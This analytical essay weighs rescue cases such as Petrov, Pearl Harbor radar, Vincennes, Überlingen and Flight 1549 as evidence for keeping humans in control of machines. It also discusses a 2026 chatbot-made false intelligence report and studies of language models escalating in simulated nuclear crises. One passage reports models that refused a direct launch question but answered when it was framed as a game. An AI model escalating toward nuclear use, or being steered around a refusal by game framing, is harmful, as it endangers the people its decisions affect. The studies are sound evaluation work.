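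The leaders could share the commanders' fear. Suppose that when this fear has misled the commanders, the leaders send the preliminary command 90% of the time and launch without waiting for explosions 20% of the time.

| Assumption, if Petrov had confirmed the alarm | All three centres accept it | Leaders then send the preliminary command | Leaders then launch without explosions | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
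| Each centre errs independently | 0.8% | 50% | 1% | 1 in 25,000 |
| The centres share a cause of error | 10% | 50% | 1% | About 1 in 2,000 |
| The leaders share it too | 10% | 90% | 20% | About 1 in 55 |

The last figure is about 450 times the first, although each command centre is equally reliable in both cases. The number of safeguards is therefore a poor measure of safety unless we also know whether a single cause could defeat several of them at once.

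The Korean airliner is an example of how this can happen. According to Chatham House, ground controllers had been tracking an American reconnaissance plane, lost it, then picked up the airliner and mistook it for the same plane. They tried to identify the aircraft, and the fighter pilot reported that it had flashing lights, but he still received the order to fire. Several people could have questioned the identification, but they were all working from the controllers' mistake.

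Petrov's crew checked the picture from the sensors, which gave the commanders a reason for doubt that did not come from the algorithm. An officer who looked only at the computer's alarm would have added little, since he would probably have made the same mistake as everyone else who relied on it. Podvig accepts that Petrov's report helped the commanders reach the right assessment, even if they would probably have reached it without him.

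Even the most pessimistic row gives a probability of necessity below 2%, though none of these numbers is an estimate of the real risk. A figure above 50% would require the leaders to have been more likely than not to fire before anything exploded. The claim that Petrov's decision probably prevented a war is incompatible with Podvig's account of the procedure. It is compatible with Blair's, but would need better evidence that Soviet leaders were ready to act on five missiles reported by a new system.

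### Other people in the chain

The second premise of the argument from rescue cases is that disaster would have followed without the intervention. If Petrov was probably not necessary, this premise is weak in its most famous example. People who favour human control can still use the case, because most of the other safeguards were also people. Officers at three command centres could have rejected the alarm, and several leaders had to agree before the missile systems would accept a launch order. Waiting for explosions was also a human decision, which a commission had made more than ten years earlier.

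The Soviet Union considered removing people from the last step of a retaliatory launch. Blair describes the resulting system, often called the Dead Hand, as automating retaliation. Podvig writes that Soviet officials in the 1980s discussed an automatic mode, in which a reserve command post would launch once it detected explosions and lost contact with the leadership. The idea did not win enough support, and the system never operated that way.

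Some evidence suggests that officers elsewhere in the chain were also willing to doubt a machine. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent the Strategic Rocket Forces, which controlled the land-based missiles, an automatic order to go on combat alert. About thirty command centres received it, and all but one recognised it as an error and did not obey. This is a better sample than a single famous officer because it includes everyone who received the order, whatever they did. But they all faced the same fault on the same day, and an order to go on alert in peacetime is easier to doubt than a report of approaching missiles. The incident also doesn't show whether the officers doubted the order out of skill or habit.

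The 1983 alarm may therefore support having several people decide in sequence, with different evidence and time to check it, more than it supports trusting one officer's instinct. A government could keep a duty officer like Petrov and still shorten the rest of the chain until his judgment was the only protection left. A chain of people also helps little if the procedure pushes them all in one direction. Blair quotes Lee Butler, a former commander of American strategic forces, describing the American system as "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch". A president in that position approves the launch but has little real opportunity to refuse. This argument leaves open whether a machine could have taken one of the places in the Soviet chain.

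Petrov deserves praise even if his decision was not needed to prevent a war. A lifeguard who pulls a child out of the water has acted well even if another lifeguard was already swimming towards the child. Podvig, who doubts that Petrov prevented a war, still writes that he "fully deserves the praise", and points out that Petrov had to contradict a computerised system that its designers were particularly proud of.

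Even a small chance of preventing a nuclear war matters a great deal. Russia Matters quotes a Stanford professor's estimate that about a hundred million people could have died on the first day. If confirming the alarm had carried a 1 in 25,000 chance of war, it would have caused an average of 4,000 deaths. With a 1 in 55 chance, the average would have been about 1.8 million. Petrov could not have known which figure was closer, but he told the BBC he knew that if he had reported an attack, "nobody would have said a word against it".

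## Good judgment or a habit of disbelief?

Petrov was right about the 1983 alarm, but an officer who disbelieved every alarm would have been right about it too. To find out whether someone can tell real alarms from false ones, we need to know how that person responds to both kinds.

Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar and psychologists later applied to people, sorts such judgments into four outcomes.

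| | The officer confirms the attack | The officer rejects the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles are coming | Hit | Miss |
| No missiles are coming | False alarm | Correct rejection |

In this table, "false alarm" means the officer's mistake, but most people use the term for the machine's. Calling the officer's mistake a *wrong confirmation* is clearer.

The theory separates two qualities that are mixed together in a single outcome. *Sensitivity* is how well a person distinguishes attacks from faults, and the *criterion* is how much evidence they demand before confirming an attack. An officer who demands impossible proof will never confirm a false alarm, but will also miss every real attack.

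The usual measure of sensitivity, *d*′, compares the share of real attacks an officer confirms with the share of false alarms he wrongly confirms. It converts each share to a position on a normal curve, in standard deviations, and subtracts the second from the first. An officer who confirms 90% of attacks and 5% of false alarms scores 1.28 − (−1.64), or about 2.9. One who confirms 1% of each scores zero, although he rejects nearly every false alarm.

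### Why disbelief is usually right

Suppose that on any night the chance of a real attack is 1 in 100,000, the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 1,000, and the system detects 95% of real attacks. Over a million nights, there would be about 10 real attacks, and the system would detect 9.5 of them on average. There would also be about 1,000 false alarms. The chance that an alarm is real is therefore 9.5/1,009.5, or 0.94%.

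Three imaginary officers would have these records over the million nights:

| Officer | Real attacks confirmed, out of 9.5 | False alarms rejected, out of 1,000 | Share of judgments that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects every alarm | 0 | 1,000 | 99.1% |
| Confirms 90% of attacks and rejects 95% of false alarms | 8.6 | 950 | 95.0% |
| Believes every alarm | 9.5 | 0 | 0.9% |

The skilled officer in the middle row is right less often than the officer who rejects every alarm, because he wrongly confirms 50 false alarms. But he is the only one of the three whose judgment adds information to the alarm.

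If an officer correctly rejected one false alarm, we can rule out that they believe every alarm, but we can barely tell whether they are skilled or disbelieve every alarm. A skilled officer rejects 95% of false alarms and a habitual disbeliever rejects all of them, so the likelihood ratio is 0.95, very slightly in favour of habit. Someone who began at even odds between the two should now be 49% sure that the officer is skilled. Ten correct rejections in a row would reduce this to 37%.

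American records from the period are just as lopsided. Podvig's 2023 essay, *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, uses declassified documents and a report to the Senate to reconstruct how American command centres handled warnings. Officers held more than 3,000 conference calls about possible missile launches in 1979 and 1980. None of the launches was an attack, so an officer who answered "no attack" every time would have had a perfect record. Most of these judgments were probably easy, since officers considered fewer than 100 events a year to be potential threats to North America.

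A habit of disbelief can be a sensible policy. With the invented figures above, an officer should confirm an alarm only if missing an attack would be more than about 105 times as bad as confirming a false alarm. By Podvig's account of Soviet plans, missing a real attack in 1983 would have given the leaders some minutes less to prepare, while confirming a false alarm carried some risk of nuclear war. But if the right policy is to disbelieve every alarm, a standing order to ignore them would work as well as an officer.

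If the chance of an attack on a particular night rises to 1 in 1,000 during a crisis, an alarm has a 49% chance of being real. An officer who rejects it out of habit then runs a nearly even risk of ignoring a real attack.

### The radar report at Pearl Harbor

A mirror case is an incident in which people behaved as they did in a famous case, but with the opposite result. On 7 December 1941, two American soldiers, Joseph Lockard and George Elliott, were operating a mobile radar set at Opana, in northern Oahu, Hawaii. Their shift ended at seven, but their truck to breakfast was late, so they left the set on. In the Army Pearl Harbor Board's *Testimony of First Lt. Joseph Lockard, Signal Corps, United States Army*, Lockard recalled that an echo appeared at about 7:02, 136 miles away, and was so large that he first suspected an equipment fault. They phoned the information centre, and Lockard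 told the officer there that it looked like an unusually large number of planes.

The officer was Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, a fighter pilot. In the Roberts Commission's *Testimony of Lieutenant Kermit A. Tyler, Air Corps, United States Army*, he said under oath that he had replied, "Well, don't worry about it." The planes were Japanese, and they began bombing Pearl Harbor about half an hour later.

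Tyler answered as he did because he thought American B-17 bombers were flying in from the mainland. He had heard a radio station broadcasting on his way to work that night, and according to Vintage Aviation News' *The Officer Who Could Have Thwarted the Attack on Pearl Harbor*, he had learned that music all night meant bombers were coming. He was right that they were due that morning. Base rates also favoured his answer, because none of the planes the radar had picked up before that day were Japanese attackers. Lockard testified that it usually picked up plenty of patrols, airliners and training flights.

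The expected bombers could explain planes to the north, but they were a poor explanation for the largest echo Lockard had ever seen. Lockard had worked with the equipment since August, so he knew the echo was abnormal. Tyler lacked the experience to judge it. The National Park Service's *Opana Mobile Radar Site* describes him as on his second day of training, and he told the commission that he had "very little" idea of his duties.

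Tyler also shared his commanders' expectations. *Critical Period*, a chapter of the Army board's report, notes that the commanders had ranked an air attack as the main threat to Hawaii in their written estimates. Yet Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the fleet, told the board in 1944 that he had had no reason to expect one. The board still judged Tyler harshly. Time's *Pearl Harbor Report* quotes the board as saying that the consequences of his action "should be imposed upon him", but Vintage Aviation News says a board cleared him of wrongdoing.

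The records do not fully agree about the officer's reason. According to a report reprinted by the Joint Committee on Pearl Harbor Attack, he thought the planes came from the aircraft carrier Enterprise. Lockard remembered only an answer like "O. K." and thought the officer's name was Miller.

It is also unclear how much would have changed if Tyler had believed the report. He told the commission that no forces were standing ready that morning. Half an hour's warning might have saved many lives, but the effect of his decision, like Petrov's, depended on what other people would have done next.

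Tyler and Petrov behaved much the same way. Each was watching over a new warning system, had only minutes to decide, and judged the warning harmless for a plausible reason. If the echo had come from the B-17s, Tyler would have been right and nobody would remember him. So anyone who credits Petrov with good judgment needs evidence besides the outcome.

### When people misread or overrule the machine

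Petrov contradicted his computer and was right. On 3 July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes contradicted theirs, apparently without noticing, and shot down an airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

The USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's statements with the ship's recorded data. The data showed that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending and identified it as an F-14 fighter. About seven minutes after take-off, the captain gave permission to fire. Fogarty concluded that the ship's combat system had worked as designed, and that stress and the expectation of an attack had led crew members to distort what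 it showed them.

In signal detection theory, this was a wrong confirmation, and a human veto did not prevent it. The captain could have held fire, but he relied on people who had misread the screens. The crew also had reason to fear missing a real attack. The year before, an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship in the Gulf, USS Stark, and killed 37 sailors after its crew failed to defend it in time. Fear of repeating one kind of error makes the other kind more likely, unless people also get better at telling real threats from false ones.

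Such errors still happen. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American fighter jets and hit one. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, the first clear warning from outside the ship came when a legal officer in the strike group noticed "blue tracks", the marking for friendly forces, on a contact that others were treating as a cruise missile.

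In the Überlingen collision, a human and a machine gave explicitly conflicting instructions. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo Boeing were flying at the same height on crossing paths over southern Germany. An air traffic controller in Zurich told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, their collision-avoidance device instructed them to climb. The Boeing's device, which was coordinating with theirs, instructed its crew to descend, and they did. The Russian co-pilot pointed out the instruction to climb, but the captain answered that the controller was sending them down. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

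The German accident investigators found that the controller had noticed the danger too late and that the Russian crew had followed his instructions instead of the device's. They also criticised the rules for such conflicts as incomplete and contradictory.

The aircraft collided because the Boeing's crew followed their device while the Russian crew obeyed the controller. Both crews would have survived if both had followed their devices, but probably also if the Boeing had stayed level while the Russian crew obeyed the controller. The case therefore supports trusting machines less than it first seems to. Overruling a machine is especially dangerous when someone else is relying on it at the same moment, and international rules now require pilots to follow the device even if a controller disagrees. An officer judging a missile alarm does not face this problem in the same form, so the collision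 is weak evidence about how well such officers judge.

We know of these three disasters because they ended badly, so they are no better than Petrov's success as a guide to the usual error rate. They do show that a person who goes against what a machine indicates can be disastrously wrong.

### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

The American false alarms show how officers can reject a warning without any special intuition. On 9 November 1979, screens at several command centres showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a test scenario had entered the live warning system. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. But the satellites and radars that should have detected a real attack showed nothing, and officers ended the alert after a few minutes.

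The alarm of 3 June 1980 lasted longer. At 2:25 a.m., a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. SAC ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD, the command that received data from all the warning sensors, reported that none had detected a launch. The SAC display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. A display at the Pentagon later showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already hit their targets. The cause was a faulty 47-cent computer chip that put the digit 2 into messages reporting the number of incoming missiles.

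The Senate report says that every command post was convinced the data were wrong. But at 2:49, nine minutes after NORAD judged the information false, the Pentagon's duty officer escalated to a more serious kind of conference that brought in senior commanders. An airborne command post for the Pacific took off two minutes later. The conference did not end until 2:57.

Podvig finds no reasonable explanation for this. He thinks the officers acted as they did because they were following checklists and assumed that an attack could come at any minute. The fault returned three days later while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and SAC again had its crews start their engines. SAC took 13 minutes to stand down after a conference had established that there was no attack. Podvig concludes that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything", though he still considers it vital.

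His evidence also supports a narrower conclusion. The officers judged correctly because they could compare the display with sensors that did not depend on the faulty chip, but they were too slow to act on that judgment and decide to stop. Even so, starting engines can be reversed, and the procedure never came close to an order to attack.

In June 1980, the size of the supposed attack would have been a poor guide to whether it was real. An officer who relied only on the idea that a real attack would involve many missiles might have doubted the first warning, of two missiles, but believed the later one, of 2,020.

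### The Chinese ship

In the incident that CNN reported in September 2026, a person working with AI made an error and other people corrected it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, which contains more about how the analyst used AI than Keating's summary suggests.

According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the analyst, who worked for Special Operations Command, gave intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest to a chatbot, which combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report and circulated the report. Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026) notes that the familiar format apparently made the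 flawed analysis look like ordinary intelligence. Shortly before the planned boarding, officials examined the report more closely and found the error.

The formatting can lower the sensitivity of everyone who reads the report later, because a careful reader has less evidence to judge by when reliable and unreliable findings look alike on the page. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that "before AI, we always had bad intel officers" who failed to question their sources. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the information came from.

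Even short summaries of the story differ over who made the mistake. Ruberry (2026), in *Experts warn of AI warfare risk*, attributes the misidentification to the chatbot, while The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes it to the analyst. Both are fair, since the chatbot produced the error and the analyst passed it on.

Not everyone draws Keating's lesson from the incident:

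- Bolt (2026), in *A False Intelligence Report Nearly Started a War With China*, presents it as exposing the limits of autonomous systems, although a person asked the question and circulated the answer.
- Three Democratic senators cite it in calling for investigations and strict professional standards with human oversight, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026).
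- The AI critics Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender use it to argue that policymakers worry too much about superintelligence and too little about unreliable AI already in use, as Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) reports.

People stopped the operation, which supports human oversight, but one person had already accepted the chatbot's answer and nobody found the error until aircraft were in the air, which is a reason not to rely on it. How much either point should count depends on why the officials looked again. If the military always checks the source of a report before boarding a foreign ship, the correction came late but was part of a working procedure, whereas it was closer to luck if one official happened to feel uneasy. It is unclear from the published accounts which of these happened.

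Other important facts are missing. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The story rests on four anonymous sources. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's breakdown of their accounts. Two sources described armed personnel preparing to board, and one of those two and a third source said that aircraft were in the air. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. Even a boarding would have led to war only if China had responded with force and neither side had backed down.

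The senators also want investigators to find out whether other serious failures in AI-assisted targeting have gone undisclosed. We would learn more from that than from another account of the same ship. But to judge how well the overseers can tell correct reports from wrong ones, investigators would also need to know how often officials doubted AI-assisted reports that turned out to be correct.

### Do Petrov's reasons show skill?

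An admirer of Petrov's judgment can reply that Petrov gave reasons for disbelieving the alarm, and reasons can show skill in a way that the outcome alone cannot.

A reason for doubting an alarm is evidence of skill if the same check would have supported the alarm in a real attack. Two of Petrov's reasons pass this test. A real attack would probably have involved far more than five missiles, and it should have left bright trails in the satellite image. Looking for these signs gave an officer some way to tell an attack from a fault.

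The number of missiles could be strong evidence. Suppose a real attack would appear as five missiles or fewer one time in 100, and a false alarm would do so half the time. Seeing only five would then favour a false alarm by 50 to 1. The chance that the alarm was real would fall from 0.94% to about 0.02% with the ordinary base rate used earlier, and from 49% to about 2% with the crisis figure.

His other reasons are weaker. The system's known flaws and his belief that Americans would not start a suicidal war would have been reasons to doubt every alarm, including a real one. His complaint that the alert looked suspiciously strong is also doubtful unless a weaker alert would have convinced him, because someone who distrusts both strong and weak alerts will never believe one. We would expect a habitual disbeliever to give these same reasons.

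Tyler had a specific reason too, so having one is not enough to show good judgment. The two men differed in how well their reasons fitted the warnings. The small number of missiles reported made an attack less likely, while the size of the echo at Opana should have made Tyler doubt that it was a routine flight.

Petrov gave his reasons years later, when he already knew he had been right. Suppose skilled officers would give specific reasons like his 90% of the time, and habitual disbelievers would construct similar ones afterwards 30% of the time. His reasons would favour skill by 3 to 1. Combined with the ratio of 0.95 for the rejection itself, they should raise confidence that he used skill from 50% to 74%. If a recording from that night contained the same reasons, and only 5% of habitual disbelievers would have given them on the spot, the figure would be about 94%.

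He admitted that he thought the odds were 50-50. This is another point in his favour, because a man who dismissed alarms out of habit would probably have felt more certain. It also means the signs he describes had not fully convinced him at the time.

Petrov's reasons make it more likely than not that he was exercising judgment, but they can't show how often he would have recognised a real attack. A small first strike on the Soviet leadership might have looked much like the alarm he rejected.

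Exercises that mix simulated attacks with simulated faults could measure both kinds of error. But officers may behave differently if they know it is an exercise, and not telling them is dangerous. The false alarms of January 1978 in the Soviet Far East and November 1979 in the United States both began when people mistook simulated attacks for real ones.

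## What would a machine have done? The Hudson River landing

People who argue from rescue cases assume that a machine in the person's place would have failed, usually without evidence, because nobody can run the same emergency twice. US Airways Flight 1549 is a partial exception. Its recorders preserved the aircraft's height, speed, heading and position when the engines lost thrust, so investigators could recreate the situation for other pilots, and engineers could give the same figures to a computer.

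### Other pilots in a simulator

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, describes the first of these tests in *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010). In April 2009, pilots flew simulators at Airbus's training centre in Toulouse, France. In 20 runs, they started just before the loss of thrust and tried to land at LaGuardia or at Teterboro Airport in New Jersey. The investigators discarded five runs because of poor data or simulator faults. In eight of the other 15, the pilot turned at once and landed safely.

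| Runway | Usable runs | Successful landings after an immediate turn |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia 13 | 7 | 5 |
| LaGuardia 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Teterboro 19 | 2 | 1 |
| All | 15 | 8 |

These pilots knew what was about to happen and what they would try to do, because the investigators had fully briefed them. A real crew needs time to notice the failure, understand it and choose what to do. To allow for this, the investigators ran one attempt in which the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning towards runway 13, and it failed.

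This result comes from a single run, though people often cite it to show that a real crew could not have returned to LaGuardia. Pilots who turned at once missed runway 13 in two of seven attempts, so a single delayed attempt would have had about a 29% chance of failing even if the delay had made no difference. With a uniform prior, one failure lowers the expected success rate from 50% to 33%, and the 90% range is still 3% to 78%.

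The case for choosing the river holds without that run, because almost half the attempts failed even with no delay, and a direct return would have taken the aircraft over Manhattan. In CBS News' *NTSB: Sully Could Have Made it Back to LaGuardia*, Airbus calls a return to runway 13 "technically feasible" but the river landing "the most appropriate decision". Sullenberger could not know whether he would reach the runway, and once he turned back he would have had nowhere else to land. The board concluded that the river offered the best chance of survival.

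The investigators also tested the water landing, starting from 1,500 feet. In 11 of 12 usable runs, the aircraft came down at an angle of 1.5 to 3.6 degrees, much steeper than the target of half a degree. The exception was flown by an Airbus test pilot who used a special technique. Sullenberger's angle was 3.4 degrees, so on this one measure he did about as well as other pilots. That makes him look less exceptional, but it strengthens the case for having a trained pilot on board, because the next emergency will probably happen to a different pilot.

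### A computer that plans the glide

Ella Atkins, in *Emergency Landing Automation Aids* (2010), tested an automatic flight planner on the same emergency. The program uses the wind and the aircraft's position, height and heading to work out which runways the aircraft can reach without engines. It ranks them by features such as length and wind direction, then plots a path of turns and straight lines to the best one, all in less than a second. The software dated from 2004 and 2005, and Atkins changed only its glide figures, to match an A320, so nobody had designed it to do well on this accident.

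Atkins ran the planner from successive points in the flight data, four seconds apart:

- Four seconds after the aircraft reached its highest point, the planner found a path to LaGuardia's runway 31.
- At eight seconds, runway 31 was out of reach, but runway 13 was not.
- At 12 seconds, only runway 22 remained, with little margin.
- At 16 seconds, the planner found no runway at all.

Atkins concludes that the aircraft could have returned if the turn had begun within about 16 seconds of the bird strike. But the clock in these tests started at the flight's highest point, which was about 19 seconds after the strike according to the NTSB's timings. By those timings, the last successful plan began about 31 seconds after the strike, and the first failed plan began at about 35 seconds. This agrees with the one delayed simulator run, and the two results together are better evidence than the run alone.

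The limit also depends on how well the damaged aircraft could glide. In *Flight Trajectory Planning for Fixed-Wing Aircraft in Loss of Thrust Emergencies*, Paul, Hole and colleagues (2017) found paths to a runway starting up to 28 seconds after the strike if the aircraft travelled 17.25 feet forward for each foot it descended. With a 10% better glide ratio, 19 to 1, they found paths starting up to 36 seconds after the strike. Their software would measure the actual glide during the emergency and revise the plan.

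Atkins made some cautious assumptions, such as no thrust at all, although the damaged engines still produced a little. Atkins also assumed a steady wind and, most generously, that the system recognised the failure at once. But fuel was still burning in both engines, and no engine on the market could indicate what kind of damage it had suffered. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to relight engines that could not be repaired in flight. A computer that took as long to conclude that the thrust would not come back would have been too late to reach a runway.

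The planner had no information about terrain or water, so once the runways were out of reach, it could not have produced a path to the Hudson. Nobody flew the paths it did produce. In Atkins's design, the pilot accepts or rejects each plan, so the study compares a pilot who has better advice with one who doesn't. The study supports giving pilots such a tool more directly than it supports replacing them.

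### What the aircraft's own computers did

The real landing was partly automatic. If a wing meets the air at too steep an angle, it stalls and the aircraft drops. The A320's flight computers limit that angle, whatever the pilot does with the controls. Sullenberger helped keep this protection working by starting the auxiliary power unit, a small extra engine that supplies electricity, about ten seconds after the strike. Starting it was also a step on the crew's checklist, but they ran out of time before getting that far. *US Airways Flight 1549 Accident Board Findings*, published by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, lists starting the unit among the actions that improved the outcome.

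The protection was active from 150 feet down to the water. Sullenberger was flying more slowly than he intended, partly because of stress and a heavy workload, and he held the control stick fully back for the last two seconds. The computers reduced the effect of his commands to raise the nose. At that speed, an aircraft without this protection might have stalled.

The automation also caused problems. Pilots raise the nose just before touchdown to slow the descent, and the FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214, US Airways Flight 1549, N106US* explains that the protection hindered this manoeuvre. The aircraft hit the water hard enough to break open the rear of the cabin. Ground-proximity alerts had also suppressed the spoken low-speed warning.

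Splitting credit for the rescue between the pilot and the computers by percentage makes little sense. If the aircraft would have crashed if either had been missing, both were necessary, and the probability of necessity could be close to 100% for each.

Luck played a large part in how many people survived. Visibility was ten miles. The aircraft happened to carry rafts for flights over open sea, though regulations did not require them on this route, and about 64 people used them. The water was 5°C, but the aircraft came down near a ferry terminal, and the first ferry arrived within about three minutes. Everyone was off the aircraft within 20 minutes. The same flying on a foggy night with no boats nearby could have ended with many deaths. The board's comparison of the river with the runways is therefore better evidence of whether Sullenberger decided well than the fact that all 155 people lived.

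### Choosing the machine

"A machine would have failed" means nothing until the speaker specifies the machine. At least three are worth considering, and they answer different questions.

| Machine in the person's place | Question it helps answer | Flight 1549 | The 1983 alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The automation of the day, acting alone | Should people have removed the human from the system they had? | It could not choose a landing site, so it would probably have crashed | A warning computer connected directly to the missiles would have launched them |
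| The best design possible at the time | Should engineers have built a system that did without the human? | It might have reached a runway if it recognised the failure quickly | A rule that required confirmation from another kind of sensor would have held fire |
| A present system | Should we keep a human in that role now? | It depends on how fast the system diagnoses the engines and whether it can choose a river | It depends on the model, its instructions and the evidence it receives |

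The difference between the first two rows can be large. Atkins quotes the aviation writer William Langewiesche, who pointed out that the A320's computers already had its height, the wind, the terrain and the nearby runways. They didn't suggest a landing site because nobody had programmed them to. Sullenberger certainly outperformed the automation on board, but that doesn't show he outperformed what engineers could have built.

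People who say that any algorithm would have launched in 1983 usually have the first row in mind. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) makes the weaker claim that the alarm "could have triggered a nuclear war" if an AI had been in control. This is true of some possible AI systems, but that is no reason to expect it of a well-designed one.

Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) says Petrov doubted the alarm because it showed only a small number of missiles and the system was untested. A programmer in 1983 could have turned those two reasons into a rule to treat a small attack reported by unproven satellites as a fault until a different kind of sensor confirmed it. The automatic retaliation system that Podvig describes would not have fired either, since nothing had exploded.

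A defender of the claim can reply that the right rule is easy to write once we know the alarm was false. Designers who feared a surprise attack might have chosen a rule that launched too readily. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), which uses Pearl Harbor as its example, describes this choice as a trade-off between false alerts and missed or late ones. An enemy who learned of a rule to ignore small attacks could also take advantage of it by launching one. These are good reasons to doubt that a government would have built a safe automatic system, but a defender who gives them concedes that the outcome would have depended on the design.

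### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can test present systems. Several recent studies put large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in charge during imaginary nuclear crises or asked them for advice.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The best-known result is in the title of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). Signalling includes alerts and threats, so the figure is not the rate at which models used nuclear weapons, though they often did. GPT-5.2 used at least tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 64% of its games, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 86%. All-out nuclear war was rare.

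GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a time limit. The simulation also included random accidents that made a player's move more aggressive than intended, and the opponent saw only the result. GPT-5.2 launched an all-out attack twice, and both times an accident had escalated a move that was already extreme.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much lower rates of nuclear use. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, many variations of 151 scenarios, each with a fixed list of options, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, though threats were more common. GPT-5.2's rate was much lower than in the games partly because each answer here was a single decision, whereas a game gave it many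 chances to use a weapon.

Asking the same question again often changed the answer. The answer was the same in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not others. One answer from a language model, like one simulator run by a pilot, is therefore weak evidence of usual behaviour.

The study has no human baseline, and the historical record can't easily supply one. Tertrais's 49 episodes all ended without nuclear use, but that is compatible with a 2% risk in each. The record is therefore only weak evidence that people are safer than these models, even if the invented scenarios are as dangerous as the real episodes.

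What a machine would have done can depend on its instructions, its settings, the language used and how the question is framed, as well as on the model. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, ran a 14-day war game with one small model playing eight countries. Adding a short instruction to think about ways to de-escalate cut the average escalation score by 57%. Making the model's output less random cut the score by 48%. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same final decision in an invented conflict and varied only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Several also refused to answer a direct question about launching, but answered when it was presented as a move in a game.

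These studies mostly ask what a country should do in a crisis, whereas Petrov had to decide whether a warning was true. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) comes closer to his task. It tested a language model on 117 cases built from real American weather-alert data, some with no alert in force. Given the alert data and a neutral prompt, the model never told users that conditions were calm during a real alert, but it raised some alarm in 87.5% of the cases with no alert. With the instructions written for actual use, it made neither mistake. Fadurudeen also found that such systems can mistake the weather service's test messages for real alerts, much as the American missile-warning system did with a test scenario in November 1979.

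It is hard to test a language model on the data from September 1983, because the story is all over the internet and models learn it in training. LLMpedia, an encyclopedia written by language models, has an entry on Petrov that includes the false alarm and the credit he received for averting a nuclear war. A model that recognises the case can give the right answer without judging the evidence, which is an even greater advantage than the briefing the simulator pilots received.

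For example, a model might recognise the story in 80% of its attempts and always reject the alarm when it does. If it rejects only 40% of similar alarms that it doesn't recognise, it will still reject the 1983 alarm in 88% of attempts. Jensen and colleagues reduced this problem by rewriting situations from the research literature so that they no longer described particular historical events. The same precaution would be sensible with human officers, who have probably also heard of Petrov.

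Changing the names and dates may not be enough, because a model could have learned from the story to disbelieve missile alarms. A fair test would mix false alarms with real attacks and vary the number of missiles and the quality of the evidence.

The 1983 alarm may also be an unusually easy case for a language model. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Jacquelyn Schneider's team at Stanford found that older models kept escalating in war games. The team suspects the cause is that the models' training texts contain much more about conflicts than about crises that ended peacefully. People have written at length about Petrov's alarm, which is rare for a crisis that ended peacefully, so a model could handle it well and still do badly with a less famous false alarm.

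## Crashes, rescues and the number of chances for each

Researchers can't repeat a fatal crash on a public road thousands of times, as they can a simulated crisis. How much the crash proves depends partly on exposure, which is the number of miles, flights or decisions in which something similar could have happened. For the Tempe crash, we have both a second-by-second reconstruction and a rough count of the miles Uber's cars had driven.

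### How the car and its supervisor failed

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. It discarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. The software's designers had also not accounted for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

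The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second, because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The operator got no warning during that second. By the time it ended, the car could not avoid Herzberg within the braking limits Uber had set, and the design did not allow hard braking just to soften a collision.

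The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. For 34% of the time the car was moving, she was looking down towards where she kept the phone, and she looked up about one second before impact. The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and react in time.

Both sides of the argument can cite this case. The car tracked a woman for more than five seconds without braking for her, and the board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The board also concluded that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures.

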